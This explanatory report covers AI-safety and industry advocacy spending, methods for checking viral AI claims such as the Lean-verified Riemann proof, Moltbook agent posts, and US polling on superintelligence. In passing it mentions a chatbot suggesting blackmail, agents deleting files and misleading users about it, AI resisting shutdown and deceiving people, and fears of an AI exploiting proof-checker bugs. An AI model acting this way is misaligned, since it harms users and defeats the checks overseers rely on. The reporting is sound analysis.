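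Abramovitch and Chen compared these scores with the price of ordinary advertising. A YouTube advertisement costs about three cents for 15 seconds of viewing, or eight minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement costs about the same per minute. But the advertising figures are unweighted, so the comparison favours the YouTubers. Mox, which offers a paid fellowship to AI safety video-makers, estimates about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, apparently without weights. That would still be 15 times as many minutes per dollar as advertising, though the estimate appears in a pitch for the fellowship.

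The data were also unreliable. A creator named Michael complained that the analysis had missed most of the viewing time for his short videos and overstated his costs. His own figures raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher costs because they included weeks of unpaid work. Michael also pointed out that the analysis credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast had about one million.

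Percy objected more fundamentally that YouTube's statistics can't show whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

### The industry's money

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its funding at $125 million by November 2026. The money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

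Leading the Future gave $20 million each to a committee that targets Democratic voters and one that targets Republicans. In advertisements that did not mention AI, the first committee praised a candidate in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", and the second praised a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

The AI company Anthropic also funds the opposition. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation and funds its own super PACs. Koltai found that these super PACs' advertisements also flattered or attacked Trump depending on the audience. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the money on elections. But Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily check whose money reached the super PACs.

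The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. They then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realised how much voters disliked AI.

Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns on issues instead of candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would promote federal regulation of AI over state laws. *WIRED* later found that a marketing agency, SM4, was pitching influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message about China. Tech Oversight Project (2026), an opponent of the big technology companies, reprinted parts of that report, including a sample line that begins,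 "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". A creator who used the line would present a sponsor's talking point as a personal discovery. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign also encouraged creators to mention risks to jobs, data privacy and national security.

In November 2026, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by the watchdog Model Republic, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling chips to China, which seems to conflict with Build American AI's warnings. The influencers' links all passed through a tracking address tied to Urban Legend, an agency that pays creators per click or other action. Most of the posts did not indicate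 any payment.

The links are good evidence that the agency was involved, but they rarely identify its client. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI, so some clients may have had no connection with the industry.

The US government has joined in. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

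### Statements designed for sharing

Signature campaigns rely on famous supporters, rather than paid creators, to attract attention. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which it backed with an opinion poll. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable.

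The early signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Journalists put the most unlikely combinations of names in their headlines, which was presumably one reason these people were invited. The list began with about 800 names and later passed 100,000. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when its conditions had been met, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

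*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, attacks only Anthropic. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The word "superintelligence" appears in the website's introduction but not in the text that people signed.

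Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that the signers ranged from Nobel laureates to "Beff Jezos", the online name of the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, also signed. Each could agree with part of the statement, since Soares opposes the race and accelerationists tend to oppose the regulation. Their signatures therefore show a shared distrust of Anthropic and can't be counted as support for a ban.

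The organisers timed the statement carefully. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, say the center led the statement. The center's earlier press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that it "joined" a coalition. Both can be true, but "joined" makes the campaign sound more spontaneous.

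### Did the campaigns manufacture the concern?

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. He is right that the movement has rich donors and a deliberate plan to reach the public. Two of its most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs say Anthropic would benefit from regulation.

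One reply is that paying for an audience is ordinary advocacy, and Sacks has recently launched a super PAC himself. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, says the group works with creators because people now get their information from them. The claims creators are paid to make may still be true, though the payment gives viewers a reason to check them.

The public's worries also don't match the message the safety groups paid for. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. If sponsored warnings had caused the hostility, extinction would probably rank higher. That research came before the surge of attention that *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traces to Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The post seems to have spread without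 paid promotion. Earlier sponsored videos may have made some of its readers more receptive, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Some Silicon Valley investors similarly claim that China pays the local activists who oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that this theory was spreading despite a lack of evidence. To prove either accusation, its supporters would have to show that the money reached people before they formed these opinions.

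Concealing payment is more serious than paying for posts, because viewers can't take a sponsor into account if they don't know about it. The best-documented hidden payments for posts about AI are on the industry's side. But the industry's critics have done most of the searching, and nobody appears to have searched as thoroughly for hidden payments by safety groups.

View counts do little to distinguish bought attention from real interest. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then drew 10 million views. Michael, the creator who disputed the cost estimates, suggests comparing likes with views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he says is 20 to 40 times too low for a video that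 nobody paid to promote. The ratio can reveal bought views, but not whether a creator was paid to discuss superintelligence with loyal fans.

People's behaviour after the payments stop is more informative. They might search for the subject, watch unsponsored videos about it or go to a meeting. A letter to a lawmaker in someone's own words is better evidence than a message sent through a campaign's online form, because the form takes little effort.

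Even then, a sponsor might only have found people who were already interested. A sponsor could test for this by advertising in randomly chosen cities and comparing interest there with interest in other cities, during the campaign and for several months afterwards. If interest rose in the chosen cities and then fell back, the campaign's effect was only temporary. Neither side seems to have published such a test.

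## Which viral claims hold up, and how can a reader tell?

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee correctly announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field. The true claim was the more surprising one, and a reader who believed all such posts, or dismissed them all, would have been wrong about one of the two.

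Viral claims about AI fall roughly into four kinds: real findings reported accurately, real findings reported without their conditions, company claims that go beyond the evidence, and fabrications. Readers can often tell which kind a claim is by tracing it to its first source and finding out who has checked it.

### An exaggerated company claim: GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how a false claim about these problems developed over three posts. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, followed with a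 post about ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

A mathematical problem that a website lists as open may already have been solved. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, criticised the sloppy wording. Weil deleted the post.

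Weil's post was a poor guide to what GPT-5 had done, but some critics then went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own", and took the mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier". But Bubeck had credited the older solution from the start, and finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work. The embarrassment over the post also turned out to be a poor guide to what later models would do. Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős had posed in 1946, as *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reported.

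### A real finding without its limits: Claude and the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easy version. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. One would then expect about 78,630 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The gap of about 130 is well under 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis implies that the gap never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts to.

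Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are numbers with a "real" and an "imaginary" part. The function equals zero at infinitely many inputs, called zeros. The hypothesis says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them.

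In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%. Staff had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself, but it soon moved on to this related question. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Howlett explained why the result was impressive but not a solution. Even a proof for "100 percent" of the zeros would not be enough, because 100% of an infinite set can leave exceptions. Perfect squares, for example, make up 10% of the first hundred whole numbers but only 0.1% of the first million, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. In this sense 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

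The mathematician James Maynard told Howlett that Anthropic's announcement was "remarkably restrained", so anyone who thought Claude had solved the problem probably got that idea from a shortened version. Howlett names nobody who made this mistake, though the headline is written as if readers might have.

Howlett's correction was right, but someone who remembered only that "AI didn't solve Riemann" would have been out of date by 20 November. Maynard saw no way to get from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis itself, and three months later Claude and a human mathematician proved it with a different approach.

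### An accurate report: the Riemann proof

On that day Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) is a good example of how to report an unchecked result. It attributed the claim to Alpöge and noted that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. It also said that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the agency that he didn't yet understand the proof but that the computer was "way pickier than I am".

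Doubt was reasonable at that point. Maier pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* (2026) that people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed the site's own Riemann headlines going back to 2000. Aaronson worried that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit a bug in Lean, since past bugs had allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1. But no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. Aaronson wasn't certain, but bet that the proof would stand.

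A Lean proof can also be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the announcement, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's usual whole numbers include zero, so a translation that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

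The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed these worries within a day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false one. Each program repeated the check itself, whereas most people in a cascade of reposts add no information of their own. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

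After that, blanket doubt was a mistake. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) follows a self-described physics graduate student who announced a potentially fatal flaw on the first day and was still posting on 23 November that the code "does not prove Riemann". Four accounts with between 170,000 and 264,000 followers each reposted one of her posts. Singal thinks she had a ready audience among people who consider AI progress to be hype, a view close to what Morris calls denial. More cautious writers could be wrong too. On the same day, in a report on Alexandr Wang's warning about superintelligence, Giella wrote that Alpöge's work "has not been checked", although the Lean community had published its checks two days earlier.

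Other people exaggerated what the AI had done. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, complained that many on social media thought AI had solved the problem alone, when an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided it for months. Alpöge's note partly supports this. He wrote that he had steered the work to the right setting, but also that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also doubts that current AI could have done it unaided, but that is a guess, because nobody has repeated the project without Alpöge. In the August work on the zeta function, Claude's supervisors did little more than encourage it.

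### Moltbook and what AI agents "want"

Moltbook is a social network that opened in January 2026. It looks much like Reddit, but its users are AI agents, and humans are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT send emails, shop and use its owner's computer. The agents debated whether they were conscious and founded a religion called crustafarianism. People shared such posts on other platforms as signs of what AI systems really want.

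The most detailed study, *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026), gives good reasons to be careful. It covers 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days. Software sorted the posts by subject, labeled the emotion in each text and measured how closely comments matched the posts they answered. Dube, Zhu and colleagues also inspected OpenClaw to see what input an agent receives before it writes.

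Some of the results sound alarming out of context. Topics about the agents' own nature made up 10.4% of all topics but attracted 21.3% of posts. Fear was the most common emotion other than neutral, accounting for 42.6% of non-neutral texts. But the software labels wording, so this doesn't show that any agent was afraid. Dube and colleagues suggest that agents sound distressed about their own condition because they learned to write entirely from human experience.

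About 62% of comments were small talk, promotion or stock replies, or had no identifiable topic. The most active 1% of agents produced 76% of all interactions, so a striking post may come from a very unrepresentative account.

According to Dube and colleagues, what an agent writes depends mainly on its context window, the text the model can see at that moment. This includes a file describing the agent's identity, its instructions, its stored notes and material from the site. Wieczorek (2026) explains in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* that the owner and the agent settle the agent's name, character and tone in their first conversation, and that a separate file, SOUL.md, sets out principles such as "have opinions".

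Suppose an owner names an agent Spartacus and describes it as a rebel who distrusts its makers. The agent then reads three posts about escaping human control and writes a fourth. A screenshot of the fourth post shows none of this context. Even if a machine wrote every word, the post may be little better as evidence of the model's aims than an actor's lines are of the actor's.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of Moltbook is due to prompts, how much to the design of the software and how much to people posing as machines. The inspection of OpenClaw is strong evidence that prompts and design matter a great deal, but it can't show how much each contributes. A better test would give otherwise identical agents different identity files and compare what they post. Human posing is even harder to detect, because an owner can tell an agent what to write. Dube and colleagues cite Li's finding that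 four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, but a very active account isn't necessarily a person posing as a machine.

People sometimes stage this kind of evidence. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, had heard the worry that AI agents would secretly exploit bugs in Lean. As of December 2026, he had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

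Prompts shape what agents write, but an agent that follows a bad instruction can still do damage. Wieczorek cites research in which OpenClaw agents deleted files and misled users about what they had done. Records of actions like these, or of the Hugging Face break-in, are much better evidence about AI behaviour than anything an agent posts about its soul.

### Inventions made for money

Some viral claims are made up, and platforms have paid people to make them. In *TikTok has an AI conspiracy theory problem*, a report for the watchdog Media Matters, Richards (2024) examined anonymous accounts that made conspiracy videos with AI-generated pictures and voices. In one video, a copy of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice, played over real footage of his show, says that "we are all probably going to die in the next few years" because of an asteroid. Another fake Rogan clip, claiming that scientists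 had captured a mythical monster called the wendigo, had 21.6 million views. A video about a hidden sabre-toothed tiger had 32.3 million.

The videos also all ran for over 60 seconds. TikTok's Creativity Program Beta paid creators only for videos longer than that. TikTok recommended a video more when people watched it for longer, which increased the payment. Creators exchanged tips in private chat groups. One had ChatGPT write a script about a faked moon landing with a hook, "proof" and an outro. Another suggested posting clips about poisoned food and then linking to a detox product.

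TikTok replaced the beta in 2024 with its Creator Rewards Program, which was also supposed to reward originality. The program kept the one-minute minimum, which was still in force in 2025. Researched and invented stories can both meet that minimum, but invented ones take much less time to produce, and AI tools have reduced that time further.

Richards didn't establish how much the accounts earned. The claim that creators could make "thousands" came partly from people who sold coaching on how to do it, so it needs checking too. None of the examples concerned superintelligence, but the same method would work for it. For example, the asteroid script could be rewritten with superintelligence as the threat.

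### A short procedure for checking a claim

1. Find the first source. This may be a post, a paper or a company announcement, and it is often more modest than the version that went viral. Bubeck's post, for instance, already said that problem 339 had been solved 20 years earlier. If the source is a screenshot or a clip, look for the original account or the full recording. The fake Rogan clips would fail here, because no such episode exists.

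2. Find the test conditions. What exactly did the system do, how much help did it have, and what did it not attempt? For a post by an AI agent, the conditions include its instructions and what it had just read. If nobody can supply them, the post is very weak evidence of the agent's aims.

3. Ask who checked it, and what they checked. A hundred reposts of one statement are still one statement. Look at the date as well, because "unverified" can go out of date within a day.

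4. Separate what happened from what is forecast. A post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes, contains both. Yudkowsky wrote that the hypothesis "has fallen", which is true. He also wrote that the methods should generalise to making AI better at building AI, and compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The proof gives this forecast some support, since forecasters a week earlier had expected one only around 2035. But the programs that confirmed the proof can't confirm the forecast.

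The claim that the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long comes from Alpöge's own note. The Associated Press attributed the figure to him, while Marcus stated it as fact and called the proof "hardly elegant". The figure describes a written version that Alpöge had decided not to publish, so outsiders could not count the pages. The Lean community had checked the code and the theorem, but not the length of the written version. On 21 November, a careful reader could therefore say only that Alpöge gave this number.

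On 23 November Alpöge admitted on X that it was a joke. The true length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). That headline fairly describes the situation in late November, but any claim about how long the proof will stay incomprehensible is a forecast. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas, while Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously, perhaps immediately.

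The checks used the 17 million lines of code, which anyone with a powerful enough computer can run. They didn't rely on Alpöge's page count, so the joke is no reason to dismiss the whole announcement.

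## What does the public understand by superintelligence, and how worried is it?

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, but few seem to have a clear idea of superintelligence until a pollster describes it. After reading a description, most say nobody should build it until it is known to be safe, or that nobody should ever build it. In September 2026, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and nearly three quarters were concerned that it might threaten human survival. Liberals have become much more worried since 2023, while conservatives' level of worry has barely changed. The polls can't show how much of this worry came from social media.

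### What people know

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted that February. Almost half (48%) had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two people who tell a pollster that AI is dangerous may therefore have different technologies in mind.

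In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven reports asking 500 US adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. Among those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. An average can therefore hide two groups who are answering different questions. People chose their own focus, so the survey doesn't prove that thinking about society makes anyone more negative.

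Familiarity with the terms is harder to measure. In April 2023, 59% of the 2,203 adults in Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about AGI, and 41% said the same about the "AI singularity", the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. Both questions explained the term first, so some people may have recognised the idea from a film without having heard the term.

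Tests of knowledge give much lower numbers. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes asking 38 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, what AGI stands for. Only 63% knew. Informal questioning on the street suggested that the figure for the general public would "round down to 0%". YouGov (2026) found in April that 34% of Americans, and only 41% of daily AI users, could identify "LLM" as "large language model". No national poll seems to have asked people to explain "superintelligence" in their own words.

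The best evidence of confusion may come from Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. In 2023 the institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, asked Americans when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would exist, and deliberately left all three undefined. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. The gap between AGI and human-level AI is odd, because AGI usually means AI at roughly the human level. The answer for superintelligence implies 2028, the date the forecasting group Sentinel now gives for superhuman AI, but this match is weak evidence of good forecasting because nobody knows what respondents took the word to mean.

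### What pollsters tell people

Surveys that define superintelligence use very different thresholds. In December 2023 YouGov asked Britons about an AI "more intelligent than the average human", a definition that would include a machine slightly cleverer than a typical adult. Even so, 60% were uncomfortable with it and 26% were comfortable.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, comes much closer to Bostrom's definition. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Examples included outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks".

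Such background information probably affects people's answers. In mid-2025, nablatheta paid a polling company to describe superhuman AI and ask whether it would ever be possible. Only 25% said yes, rising to 35% about half a year later. Yet 67% of Bryson Gillette's respondents that autumn expected someone to develop it, and about half expected this within five years. The higher figure is more likely to come from respondents having just read that two famous companies are building it, which makes it easier to believe in, than from opinion moving that far and back within months. The samples also differed, and nablatheta's can't be checked because the polling company's terms forbid naming it.

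### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Besides superhuman AI, the survey covered "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. This is roughly what others call AGI.

In total, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should do so until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 30% chose "never", so fewer than half of this group wanted a permanent ban. For expert-level AI, the total was 57%, including 17% who chose "never". Just 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible. On other questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

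The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presented these results three days before the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Because the institute campaigns on this issue, its poll questions deserve scrutiny, but the description given to respondents mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

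The survey also tested people's knowledge of AI by asking whether it could already do each of 16 things. Bryson Gillette rated knowledge as high for the 24% of respondents who got 12 to 16 right, moderate for the 61% who got 8 to 11, and low for the 15% who got 7 or fewer. Most respondents knew that AI can recommend films and that it can't feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

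High scorers were more cautious about superhuman AI. Seventy-two percent of them wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it, compared with 49% of low scorers. Similarly, 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it.

Deception and resistance to shutdown counted as correct answers, so people who already thought AI dangerous were more likely to score well. The score therefore can't show that learning about AI makes people worry about superintelligence. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about the benefits: 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may have had no firm opinion about the risks or the benefits.

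People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly showed the opposite pattern. 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. Whether people who know about AI appear more or less worried therefore depends on whether a pollster tests their knowledge or asks them to rate it themselves.

### How superintelligence compares with other worries

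Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Superintelligence came thirteenth, ahead of only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems, according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses.

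People were more worried about superintelligence than its thirteenth-place ranking suggests. Its average rating was above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Many neighbouring items also had overlapping margins of error, so a second survey might easily move superintelligence up or down several places. Participants had also read an alarming definition, in which an AI "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity".

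About half the participants also read a longer description of each concern. The one for superintelligence described a scenario with a billion cooperating AIs and "the end of all life on earth". Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no clear difference either.

Worries rank differently when a poll offers a different list. In one of nablatheta's polls, 57% worried about losing control of AI, almost the same as the 56% who worried about jobs and wages, though misinformation again came first with 70%. The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranked last. People seem to worry more about harms they have already met online, but the exact rank of superintelligence is not worth quoting without the rest of the list.

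### The polls of autumn 2026

Concern about AI, beliefs about how likely disaster is, and support for a policy are separate opinions, though headlines often conflate them. Someone can be concerned about AI, think disaster unlikely and not want a ban on developing it.

Three polls from September 2026 show the difference. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked mainly about concern and policy. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll that asked more than 2,000 adults to estimate the risk. The third poll is CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

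| Opinion | Poll and publication date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac, 30 September | That future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Concern | CBS News, 18 September | That AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Likelihood | Politico, 16 September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds say at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain"; 22% say very small or none |
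| Policy | Quinnipiac, 30 September | What US companies should do about powerful AI | 30% stop until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Policy | CBS News, 18 September | The pace of development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
| Policy | Politico, 16 September | Whether AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause | 48% agree |

The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned don't necessarily think disaster is likely, because the question was worded only in terms of AI that "could potentially" threaten survival. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because some people answer according to how worried they are overall and others according to how terrible the outcome would be. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) replaced "concerned" with "fear". Landymore's headline went further and called the majority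 "terrified", although the Politico question was about probability, not feelings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the same result more accurately.

Estimates of likelihood are also less precise than they look, since "moderate" might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said the same of an act of God, and 44% said it of AI. Because humanity can be wiped out only once, people who gave this answer for several causes can't have meant a high probability for each.

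Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI could therefore say they are very concerned about human survival without believing in superintelligence. The questions refer to "future AI systems", "advanced AI" and "AI models", so the answers are not direct evidence of opinions about superintelligence.

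Support for action is broad but mostly moderate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, nearly three times as many as wanted development to stop. The public is less suspicious of the warnings than some critics are. Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

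### Has concern grown?

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and in March 2025 it was 37%. Concern fell during the period when AI companies were starting to call their goal "superintelligence".

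The Sentience Institute used almost the same wording in 2023 and found 52% concerned, several points above YouGov. Differences this large between pollsters are a good reason to follow one pollster's results over time rather than combine several.

Meanwhile, more people began to name AI as an extinction risk without being asked about it specifically. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share who included AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey. Each survey covered only about 300 people from an opt-in panel. Otto calls the method rough and doesn't think the 24% means much by itself. But the rise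 is probably real, and it is compatible with YouGov's decline. More people may know the argument that AI could end humanity, while fewer say it worries them when asked directly.

The best-known early figure on policy also comes from the Sentience Institute, which found in 2023 that 63% supported banning AGI that is smarter than humans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 30% chose "never", but respondents could also choose to wait for proof of safety, so the two figures don't show that support for a ban has halved.

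Readers should check what any 63% refers to, because the number keeps turning up:

- PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a separate survey, in which 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.
- In July 2026, 63% told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly.
- Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives 63% as the exact figure behind Politico's "two thirds".

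Attitudes to AI in general had become more negative before the autumn of 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of respondents said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The overall figure was about the same as in 2023, but among adults under 30 it had risen from 30% in 2023 to 47%.

### Is the subject becoming partisan?

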